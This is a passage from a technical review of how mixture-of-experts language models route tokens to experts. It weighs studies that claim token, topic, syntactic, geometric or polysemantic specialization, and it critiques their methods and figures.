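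The path a token takes through the experts comes close to identifying it. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a transformer to reconstruct text from expert selections alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. But a layer that uses 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible selections, so a combination can identify a token even if every expert in it processes a mix of unrelated tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that each expert specializes in particular tokens.

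In a 2026 analysis of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE, Silvestre Lopez reports that experts in all three models differ mainly in the kind of token they process, such as punctuation, capitalized tokens, function words or content words. Even the expert with the strongest preference for a topic was at just 1.6 to 2.3 times the uniform level. The figures for parts of speech are larger. In OLMoE, a top-$k$ percentage of 48.8% means that the router selected each of the top 8 experts for about 49% of the tokens on average, or 3.9 times the uniform level. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and measures, but it suggests that OLMoE's router responds more to the kind of word than to the topic.

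The topic figure seems to conflict with the result that one OLMoE expert processes nearly all tokens in scientific preprints, eight times the share it would get if tokens were spread evenly across experts. The choice of texts may explain part of the difference, since preprints are full of typesetting commands and mathematical symbols that ordinary prose about physics lacks.

Not every sparse model sorts tokens by punctuation. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a modified router that sent 78% of code tokens to one expert and 71% of proper nouns to another. The router spread function words and punctuation, the classes that stand out in most of the other studies, over many experts.

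### Position

In Mixtral, neighboring tokens often go to the same experts. If the router picked 2 of 8 experts at random, the next token would avoid both of the previous token's experts with probability 6/8 × 5/7, so the chance of at least one repeat would be

$$1 - \frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%.$$

Jiang and colleagues measured rates of 45% to 50% in the first layer, depending on the dataset, and 62% to 67% in layer 15. For the first-choice expert alone, the rates were about 14% in the first layer and 24% to 28% in layer 15, compared with 12.5% by chance. Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) finds that consecutive tokens share nearly twice as many experts as chance predicts. In a layer that uses 8 of 64 experts, they would share almost two experts instead of one.

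Neighboring tokens using the same expert does not show that any expert specializes in a position. An expert for a position would be active at, say, the 500th token of most texts, whatever the words were. Neighbors can share an expert anywhere in a text, probably because they share much of their context. The rates by layer support this explanation. Hidden states in the first layer mostly reflect the token itself, and neighbors are usually different tokens, so repeats there are close to chance. Repeats become more common once attention has mixed in the context.

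Xue and colleagues looked for position preferences by plotting the share of tokens routed to each expert at each position in the sequence. The shares varied somewhat, and tokens at nearby positions tended to go to similar experts, but routing was much less concentrated by position than by token. Texts also tend to open with titles and introductions, so an expert used heavily near the start might be responding to those rather than to position.

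Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, argue that routers use position. They trained a classifier about as complex as a router on the vectors that enter OLMoE's first MoE layer. In sequences of 256 tokens, it identified which half a token came from with 91.7% accuracy, but whether the token's position was odd or even with only 49.9% accuracy, no better than chance. Rough information about position therefore reaches the router, but this does not establish that the router uses it, because hidden states contain plenty of information that has no effect on routing. A direct test would put the same passage early in some sequences and late in others, after unrelated text, and check whether the experts change.

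OpenMoE's other position effect arises because each expert could accept only a fixed number of tokens. Once an expert was full, the model dropped any later tokens routed to it, meaning that expert did not process them. If a conversation begins with many line breaks that all go to one expert, that expert may be full before later tokens are routed to it. Xue and colleagues found that the model dropped few tokens on text like its training data, even after position 1,500, but dropped many late tokens on multilingual text and on instructions. Fine-tuning it on conversations made little difference.

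The OpenMoE paper suggests that dropped tokens probably explain why its model did worse on the second turn of a conversation benchmark, where its score fell from 4.69 to 3.26. But TinyLLaMA, a dense model that has no experts and so drops no tokens, fell further, from 4.08 to 2.54. Dropping makes a token's processing depend on its position, but only after the router has chosen an expert, so it isn't evidence that any expert specializes in late tokens. The effect is also absent from models that never drop tokens, such as Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE.

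### Why a router might learn tokens first

Routing settles early in training. In OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found that after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of expert selections already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% by chance. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), most layers passed 70% by the midpoint of training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that routing becomes fixed even earlier when the training data repeats.

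Xue and colleagues saw almost no change in token routing between OpenMoE's checkpoints, even after they cut the amount of code in the data and changed the training objective. They inferred that the router had learned its assignments around the warmup, the opening phase when the learning rate rises. But their earliest checkpoint came after 200 billion tokens, about ten times the length of the warmup, so they could not observe when the routing became fixed.

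The feedback loop that makes load balancing necessary can also explain why assignments persist. Take a simplified layer in which the loss on a token is an average of the experts' own losses $\ell_i$, weighted by the router's probabilities $p_i$. If $z_i$ is expert $i$'s score before the softmax, then

$$L = \sum_i p_i \ell_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i(\ell_i - L).$$

Training adjusts each score to lower the loss, so the score rises for any expert whose loss is below average. Suppose two experts each have probability 0.5, with losses of 1.9 and 2.1. The average is 2.0 and the derivatives with respect to their scores are −0.05 and +0.05, so the router shifts toward the first expert. That expert is then trained on more tokens like these and improves further. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves a version of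 this result in which even a weak advantage pushes the router toward a decisive choice.

The loop would reinforce a division by topic just as well, so it doesn't explain why experts specialize by token first. One likely reason is that token identity is available from the start of training. Until attention learns to gather useful context, a hidden state contains little besides the token, so the router can't yet sort by topic. Common tokens also appear in almost every batch, so the router gets the most training on them. And dividing tokens by word class keeps loads even within short stretches of text, which dividing them by topic usually can't.

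Specialization may also depend on whether the router chooses an expert for each token or for a whole sequence. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, who found that routing each token separately often produced experts for shallow syntactic features, while routing whole sequences encouraged experts for domains. When a whole sequence goes to one expert, that expert processes the commas along with the words around them, so it can hardly specialize in commas.

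Specialization that appears early in training can weaken later. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) tracked how much an expert's selection revealed about a token's linguistic category in a small English–German model. The dependence appeared quickly and stayed stable, then weakened after the eighth pass through the data without disappearing, so a study that stopped at the eighth pass would have overestimated it.

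### From the early models to those of 2026

The early findings may not hold for current models. *ST-MoE* itself reports that improvements found in small models often vanished or reversed with longer training or larger models. OpenMoE scored 26.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing gives 25%. A model that has learned so little about law or biology may not represent those subjects well enough to route tokens by subject. Many newer models also have far more experts per layer, and some balance the load across experts over much more text, which makes it easier for experts to specialize by topic.

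Hayashi and colleagues ran the best check on a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 8 of 256 routed experts per token. They generated 851 programs from a single prompt for an array-sorting function and compared the experts selected at matching positions. Two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. In the first layer, two programs shared about 6.6 of 8 experts where their tokens were the same and 1.5 where they differed. By layer 20, the figures were about 4.9 and 2.6. The token was still the better predictor of routing, but context had a clear effect in the middle layers.

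Even these numbers probably overstate the role of the token, because all the programs did the same job and repeated tokens appeared in similar contexts. In 20 pairs of programs that began identically and then diverged, the overlap for identical tokens fell from about 5.9 experts just after the split to 3.6 after 200 more tokens.

Silvestre Lopez reports a compatible pattern in three older models, where experts are more selective in the early and late layers than in the middle. DeepSeek-V4's design also fits, since its first few layers select experts by token ID alone. Its designers presumably judged that ignoring context there does little harm. A label such as "the comma expert" is therefore most plausible near the start of a model.

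*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) finds that the experts for a single word change with its context, especially in later layers. Some of this change follows syntax. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* traces 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and finds visibly different paths for colons that mark a type in Python, introduce a phrase, or separate hours from minutes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise finds that paths group tokens by linguistic function without supervision. The colons are good evidence for the syntax view because the token is the same in all three cases, but the pattern is in whole paths, not single experts.

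## The case that routing follows no human category

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that people often have no word for what a router sorts by. The topic, token and syntax views all assume that they do. On the paper's account, a router responds to where a token's hidden state lies in a space the model has learned, and that space need not match human categories. Explaining what experts specialize in would then be at least as hard as explaining hidden states, which researchers have not managed even for dense models.

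### Similar hidden states get similar experts

The usual router is linear. It has one learned vector $r_i$ for each expert, and expert $i$'s score for a token with hidden state $x$ is the dot product $r_i \cdot x$. If $R$ is the matrix with these vectors as its rows, the scores for two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $x'$ differ by $R(x - x')$, so tokens with nearby hidden states must get similar scores.

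Proposition 1 in the paper sharpens this by using the fact that hidden states lie mostly along a limited number of directions. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that keeps the main directions and discards the rest. Then

$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \le \lVert R\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert + \lVert R(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert.$$

Here $\lVert R\Pi \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The first term multiplies this factor by the distance between the hidden states along those directions. The second term covers the discarded directions and is small if the hidden states barely differ there.

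The proposition limits how much scores can differ, but it doesn't guarantee that the router picks the same experts. If one expert makes the cutoff with a score of 1.01 and the next misses it with 1.00, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found something like this when they kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions. Most tokens kept their first-choice expert, but more than 40% of tokens got a different expert in sixth place.

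The converse of the proposition is false. When a router turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, there are at least 1,984 independent directions that don't affect the scores, and hidden states that differ only along those directions get identical scores. Suppose $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. The hidden states $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 9)$ are far apart, but both give expert 1 a score of 2 and expert 2 a score of 1. Choosing the top $k$ discards more information, since the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

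To test this, the researchers compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but some tokens with different hidden states did too. The paper's abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proposition and these plots support only "sufficient".

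The pattern also held for whole texts. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematics texts, those with more similar average hidden states used more similar sets of experts. Two texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than two from the same collection, which would explain why studies find different experts active in different domains.

### The same word in different contexts

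A hidden state depends on both the token and its context, so routing should too. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, the first layer sent the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday and coding contexts, but later layers had less overlap. Overlap also fell in later layers for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that OpenMoE's "context-independent specialization" came from too little training.

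These are single examples, but they agree with the larger test by Olson and colleagues, in which two uses of a word shared fewer experts when their senses differed. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, where 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between river and finance contexts. The few shared experts mostly handled function words.

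### What load balancing removes

Proposition 2 concerns the part of the hidden state that all tokens have in common. Write the hidden state of token $j$ as $x_j = \mu + \xi_j$, where $\mu$ is shared and the $\xi_j$ average to zero. With $T$ tokens and $N$ experts, a simplified balancing penalty is

$$L = \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(Rx_j) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \Bigr\rVert^2,$$

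where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The penalty is zero when the average probability of every expert is $1/N$. If the scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, and each probability is about $1/N$ plus $1/N$ times the amount by which that expert's score exceeds the mean score. Averaging over tokens cancels the $\xi_j$ and leaves

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \bigl\lVert R\mu - \overline{R\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \bigr\rVert^2,$$

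where $\overline{R\mu}$ is the mean of the entries of $R\mu$.

Suppose the shared part adds 0.3, 0 and −0.3 to the scores of three experts. It raises the first expert's average probability by about 0.1 and lowers the third's by about the same amount, so the penalty is about 0.02. If the shared part adds 0.3 to all three scores, the probabilities don't change and the penalty is zero. Training on the penalty therefore pushes the router to make the shared part add the same amount to every score, so that it no longer affects which experts are chosen.

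This could explain why balancing over small batches weakens topic specialization. In a batch that contains only code, the shared part includes whatever marks the text as code. Let $\mu_c$ be the average hidden state of a code batch and $\mu_l$ that of a legal batch. The penalty is zero on both batches only if $R\mu_c$ and $R\mu_l$ each give all experts equal scores. Then $R(\mu_c - \mu_l)$ also gives them equal scores, so the average difference between code and law cannot favor any expert. If a batch mixes code and law equally, only the average of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_l$ has to give all experts equal scores, so one expert can score higher on code as long as it scores correspondingly lower on law.

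Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, observed the effect that the proposition is meant to explain. Experts specialized clearly by domain only when load was balanced over the whole training batch. Many experts then had selection frequencies above 20% on mathematics text, whereas no expert exceeded 15% on code or mathematics text when load was balanced over a few sequences at a time.

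They also checked whether the larger batch helped because of its size or its variety. In one run, they computed the balance from a random sample of the whole batch, using no more tokens than the original small batch contained. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and better than with the small batch (8.167), so variety accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This fits the proposition, although the comparison measures prediction error, not specialization.

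The proposition relies on strong simplifying assumptions, namely that scores are small and that the router is trained only to balance loads. A real router also has to help predict text, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the effect to be partial. Their evidence from trained models is suggestive. In gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing penalty, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, and the router gives less weight to the component they share. They did not see this pattern in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, two models balanced by adjustable biases. But those models also used a different optimizer, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared component to suppress.

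The problem should also matter less in newer models such as Qwen3, which balances expert load over the whole batch, as *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) notes.

### Routers and experts learn matching geometry

If the router only determined which expert receives a token, its geometry might reveal little about what the expert computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that training links the two. Expert $i$'s score is $r_i \cdot x$, so by the chain rule the gradient for $r_i$ is some number times $x$. An expert also begins by taking dot products of $x$ with its own weight vectors, and their gradients are other numbers times the same $x$. Without a balancing penalty, tokens that go elsewhere contribute to neither. The router's vector for an expert and the expert's input weights thus build up from the hidden states of the same tokens. (Common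 optimizers rescale the updates, so this makes a match likely without guaranteeing it.)

Ahrac and colleagues found that experts with higher router scores also responded more strongly to the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a smaller version of DeepSeek-V4. They measured an expert's response by the lengths of the first two vectors it computes, called gate and up. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly on both measures in all 16 layers. In Qwen3, their gate response was stronger in all 48 layers, but their up response was stronger in only 13. In the DeepSeek model, their gate response was stronger in 22 of 40 layers.

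They also replaced the learned router with a rule that keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to each expert and routes new tokens to the experts with the closest averages. In models with about a billion parameters, this rule gave a perplexity of 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router. Much of what a router learns therefore seems to be a summary of the tokens its experts have already received.

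Routing is somewhat better evidence of an expert's function because routers and experts train together. An expert that receives many legal tokens also adjusts its weights to them. But the same is true of any group of tokens, including one that nobody could name, and an expert's strong internal response to a token doesn't show what the expert does with it.

In another comparison, a balancing penalty made the router's vectors for different experts much more alike. Their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. Ahrac and colleagues take this as a sign that specialization eroded, but Proposition 2 suggests that cosine similarity can exaggerate the loss. If all the vectors gain the same component, their similarity rises, but every expert's score changes by the same amount and the router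 still selects the same experts. Perplexity differed little between the two models, at 15.09 with the penalty and 15.01 without it.

Experts also cover overlapping regions of the space of hidden states. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found the 128 directions that best describe each expert's inputs, in three layers of each of six models. These directions differed between experts about as much as they varied within a single expert's inputs. Still, the chosen experts' directions described a token better than those of other experts with similar loads. In the median case, the alternatives left 28% more of the hidden state unexplained. The router is therefore selective, but the overlap makes it harder to justify naming an expert for a single topic.

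### Where the patterns defy intuition

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then tested whether expert use follows distinctions a person would expect. They ran three MoE models on answers that 60 models had written to 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics contest. For each answer, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They measured the overlap between two answers' sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common would overlap by 15/25, or 60%.

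Each comparison measures how much the experts used by one MoE model overlap when it reads different texts, although the abstract could suggest a comparison between the experts of different models. The overlap was about 60% both for answers to the same question written by different models and for answers to different questions written by the same model. It was considerably higher for two answers to the same question written by the same model.

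The way an answer is written therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves. This counts against labeling experts very specifically, for example by type of contest problem. It is weak evidence about broad topics, because every answer was about mathematics, and experts for mathematics would be active in all of them. Testing whether experts specialize by topic would require answers from the same models on other subjects, such as law or history.

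A second test compared routing while a model read a prompt with routing while it wrote the answer. The researchers gave Ling-mini, another MoE model, pairs of prompts that differed in the concept to explain, the style of explanation or the language for solving a problem. While the model read the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. Once the model began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt gave no indication of which pairs would diverge.

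In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for two unrelated prompts: a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged as the model worked on its answer to the question. The researchers suspect that this model's late layers represent the beginning of its reply, which has the same format for every prompt. They did not find a comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-tuned model that does not produce long reasoning, so the result may be specific to certain models. An analyst who recorded only prompts in gpt-oss-20b could miss differences that would appear in the answers, and conclude that topic does not affect routing in the late layers.

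### The "Standing Committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a related case against topic experts in *The Illusion of Specialization* by looking for experts used across topics. They divided the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's weights for all experts, by default at the last token only, and averaged them by domain. They kept the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains (at least eight of the nine). From these, they selected those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation between domains. They call this group the Standing Committee.

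The domains shared most of their leading experts. The overlap between two domains' top-$k$ sets, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged about 0.87 in each model. In OLMoE, where $k = 8$, two domains that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs must have shared seven or all eight.

| Model | Layers | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where it exceeds half |
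|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5%–44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4%–70.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2%–67.0% | 5 |

The committee receives most of the routing weight in only 15 of these 90 layers, although according to the abstract it "consistently captures the majority of routing mass". The shares are still large. In OLMoE's fifth layer, one expert has 14.5% of the weight, about nine times an even share.

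Recording only the last token could explain much of this. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, often with a word like "Answer", and the model then predicts a letter. Experts that handle this step would look common to all domains even if other experts had processed the chemistry or the law earlier in the question. Recording only the last token would also explain how so few experts can dominate in models trained to spread tokens evenly across experts, since last tokens are a tiny fraction of all tokens.

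Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, and again found small committees with large shares. They present this as evidence that the pattern does not depend on MMLU. But across the 14 layers they list, only 8 of the 28 web-text committee members are also in the same layer's MMLU committee, and in six layers the two committees have no members in common. Routing seems to be concentrated in general, but on different experts for different kinds of text.

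The study also does not rule out topic experts outside the committee. Committee members repeatedly handled words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many other experts, depending on context. Ablating the committee made the model's answers much worse, but the study did not compare this with ablating random experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that such committees reflect information common to all the hidden states, perhaps because the texts have a similar structure.

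### Does geometry rule out topics?

Proposition 1 holds for any linear router, including one with random weights and one that sorts text perfectly by subject, so we can't use it to determine which kind a trained model has. Suppose hidden states have a direction that records how closely text relates to law, with a value of 3 for legal tokens and 0 for all others. If one expert's router vector has length 1 and points along that direction, that expert's score is 3 points higher for legal tokens than for others. Geometry fully explains this routing, but the expert is still a law expert in terms of which tokens the router selects it for.

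Whether routing follows topics thus depends on what hidden states encode and which parts the router uses. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* starts from the same linear map and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The paper grouped tokens across nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, using either the part of the hidden state that affects routing or the part that doesn't. Samples of ten tokens from a group contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average when the grouping used the part that affects routing. They contained 1.1 when it used the other part, because those groups were mostly repeats of one token. Tokens that followed the same path through the experts included "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

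Those groups make sense to a person, so the conclusion that routing follows no human category is too strong. But they are much narrower than law or mathematics, and they describe paths rather than single experts.

The geometric argument weakens labels that analysts infer from routing counts. If an expert receives a large share of legal tokens, many of those tokens have hidden states that score highly against its router vector. Other tokens may score just as highly, because very different hidden states can produce the same scores. An expert used heavily for contracts might be used as heavily for instruction manuals, and an analyst who sampled only law, code and fiction would miss this. The counts can also change with the writer, with the position in the text, and between a prompt and its answer. To justify calling it a legal expert, an analyst would have to identify which properties of a hidden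 state raise the expert's score and check whether they relate to law.

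## The case that experts do narrow jobs, one or many

An expert's job could be much narrower than a topic without depending on particular words. Two studies from 2026 defend versions of this view but disagree about how many jobs an expert has. Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert typically does one job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features, so no short name can describe it. Both groups studied OLMoE, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

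### One job per expert

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. Each expert in OLMoE computes 1,024 numbers from the hidden state, one per neuron, and builds its output from them. The researchers chose 58 token properties, such as being a verb or appearing in a LaTeX fraction, and tested how well a classifier could detect each one from a few neurons. In MoE models, the best single neuron often did almost as well as 64 neurons. Single neurons did worse in dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. This suggests that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models.

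The comparison somewhat favors MoE models. The researchers kept the best result from any part of the model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from (64 in each of 16 layers), while the dense OLMo-7B has only 32 feed-forward networks. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

An expert with 1,024 neurons could respond to a thousand unrelated concepts even if each neuron responds to only one. Herbst and colleagues assume that the router prevents this by sending each expert related tokens, but Lasy and colleagues dispute this assumption.

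To label whole experts, Herbst and colleagues took one random 32-token passage from each document in a version of the Pile until they had 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 passages. For each expert, they scored every passage by the expert's largest contribution (routing weight times output length) to any token in it. They kept the 40 highest-scoring passages and randomly split them into 20 for writing the label, 10 as positive examples for testing it, and 10 as negative examples for other experts. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, wrote the labels and judged the test passages. The labeling prompt asked for a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words about the expert's role.

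The score for a label is its F1, which combines precision $P$ (the fraction of accepted passages that really belong to the expert) and recall $R$ (the fraction of the expert's passages that the judge accepts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Most experts scored above 0.8 across eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5 and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores were highest in Qwen3, which uses the smallest fraction of its experts per token.

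The failures the paper examines mostly came from labels that were too narrow. The label for expert 10 in OLMoE's layer 15 covered only verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert also predicts ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Every passage the judge accepted was correct, but the judge accepted only one in ten of the expert's passages, so F1 was 2 × 1 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.18.

The LaTeX expert, number 17 in the same layer, scored a perfect 1.0. It contributes most at letters and symbols inside nested formulas, where it makes closing braces more likely. Another expert, in layer 14, mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it contributes most when a term from a role-playing game is likely to come next, and it raises the probability of words like "raid" and "spell". It would look like an expert for function words if judged by its most frequent tokens.

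A high score does not guarantee that the label is right, though. Gemini described expert 60 in layer 9 as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, a label that scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and concluded that the expert detects recurring letter patterns, such as "iy" and "uru". One of its top passages was about GuruFocus, a financial website. Asian and African names contain many of these patterns, so the wrong label still predicted most of the passages.

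Other labels hardly distinguish one expert from another. In ERNIE's layer 4, the label for expert 38 is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and at least six other labels are close variations on it. Some labels combine things with no obvious connection, despite the request for a single hypothesis. One ERNIE expert's label covers both the word "for" and digits in mathematical expressions.

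### Tests beyond the original passages

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether labels predict an expert's behavior on new text. They chose 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 test cases for each, using only its label. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then ranked all the experts in the same layer by how much each one's output directly raised the score of the target word.

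The labeled expert usually ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80% of the time.

These results are weaker than they look. OLMoE's router selects eight experts per token, and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. With even routing, an expert would be unselected for 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is no better than chance. The test does show that many labels predict where the router will use an expert in new sentences. But sentences written from a label about idioms only test idioms, and an expert with ten unrelated jobs could pass the test for any one of them, so passing doesn't show that a label covers everything the expert does.

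Another measure does not depend on labels. Herbst and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, with between 10 and 5,000 clusters. With 10, each cluster is very broad, while one of the 5,000 contains just words about bees and honey. Let $P$ be the distribution of an expert's words over the clusters, $Q$ the average distribution for the layer, and $M = (P + Q)/2$. The specialization score is

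$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The score is 0 if an expert's distribution over clusters matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions share no clusters. The researchers computed it separately for the tokens an expert receives and the words its output promotes. They subtracted from each result the score that a random sample of the same size would have.

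In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted words were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The LaTeX expert's score rose from 0.05 to 0.35. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts do precise tasks rather than cover broad domains.

To see what this pattern can and can't establish, suppose that two narrow clusters, chemistry and astronomy, merge into a broad science cluster, and two others, cooking and sport, merge into a broad leisure cluster. The layer as a whole promotes all four narrow clusters equally.

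- A science expert that divides its output evenly between chemistry and astronomy scores 0.31 with either set of clusters.
- An expert that divides its output evenly between chemistry and cooking scores 0 with the broad clusters, because half of its words are about science, just like the layer's average. With the narrow clusters it scores 0.31.

The chemistry-and-cooking expert fits the pattern in OLMoE even though it does two unrelated jobs. The scores are therefore good evidence against broad topic experts, but they don't show whether an expert does one narrow job or several.

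The scores for incoming tokens also suggest that the LaTeX label is incomplete. Even with 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scored only 0.065, so the tokens it received were close to an average sample of the layer's tokens. Its score of 0.35 for promoted words is about what an expert would get if 55% of those words came from clusters that the rest of the layer never promoted and the other 45% matched the layer's average, so it could do much besides closing brackets.

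### A collection of unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains many more fine-grained categories, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts. Medicine, for example, includes anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Some experts must therefore handle several micro-domains, and the paper considers two hypotheses about how these are grouped. Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are similar, so a name like "the medical expert" can fit. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, they are mostly unrelated.

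The paper gives two reasons to expect a single expert to handle a collection of unrelated concepts. One is that when a network stores two concepts in the same neurons, they interfere mainly when both are active at once. Spices and C++ code rarely come up together, so one expert can handle both with little confusion, whereas two features of legal text would often be active together and cause errors.

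Jacobs and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Lasy and colleagues, because interference during training is a reason to give unrelated subtasks to different experts. Related features may also require the same knowledge, which a single expert could store once. Lasy and colleagues therefore explain how a mixed expert can work well, but they don't establish that training will produce one.

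The other reason is that load balancing over small batches prevents any expert from taking a whole domain. But the router could divide tokens by word class, which would give each expert a coherent job. The argument therefore counts against topic experts more than it supports unrelated collections. OLMoE was also trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which can contain many domains, so the argument applies to that model only if the balancing covered smaller groups of text.

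To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders. The router selects an expert if its score exceeds a threshold set by the competing experts. The researchers estimated how much each feature of the hidden state raised an expert's score relative to that threshold. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and, for each expert, kept the 20 features that contributed most to its selection. A language model described every feature, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

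If an expert covered one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, the expected number of clusters would be

$$50\left[1 - \left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6.$$

The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each in the deepest layer the researchers tested. An expert's features are more alike than chance would predict but far from a single cluster.

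A prediction of exactly one cluster is strict, since even a genuine law expert might have features for citations, contracts and patents that fall into different clusters. The count also doesn't show how an expert's features are divided among clusters. An expert with 10 features in one cluster and 10 others in a cluster each occupies 11 clusters, close to the observed averages, yet half of its features share a theme. We therefore can't determine from the average count whether experts typically have a main job with some extras or no main job at all.

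The individual cases are more persuasive. One expert's description combines C and C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs. Another expert, in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, responds to words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", to code and formal notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. It is hard to think of a single job that would cover all of these.

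Lasy and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict routing from the features active at each token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 fell from 0.79 with 128 features per token to 0.28 with one. They take this as further evidence that experts are polysemantic. But F1 would also fall if an expert had one job that required several features at once, such as handling closing brackets inside formulas in LaTeX documents. If an expert had several unrelated jobs, different features could each lead to its selection without the others.

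RouterInterp, their method for describing experts, can describe an expert as doing many jobs. For each of an expert's 45 most important features, a language model is given passages where the feature is active, some in which the router selects the expert and some in which it doesn't. The model then writes a description with one part for each distinct pattern it finds. A second model uses the description to judge 100 passages, 15 of which contain tokens that the router sent to the expert.

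| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where contribution peaks, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| An expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

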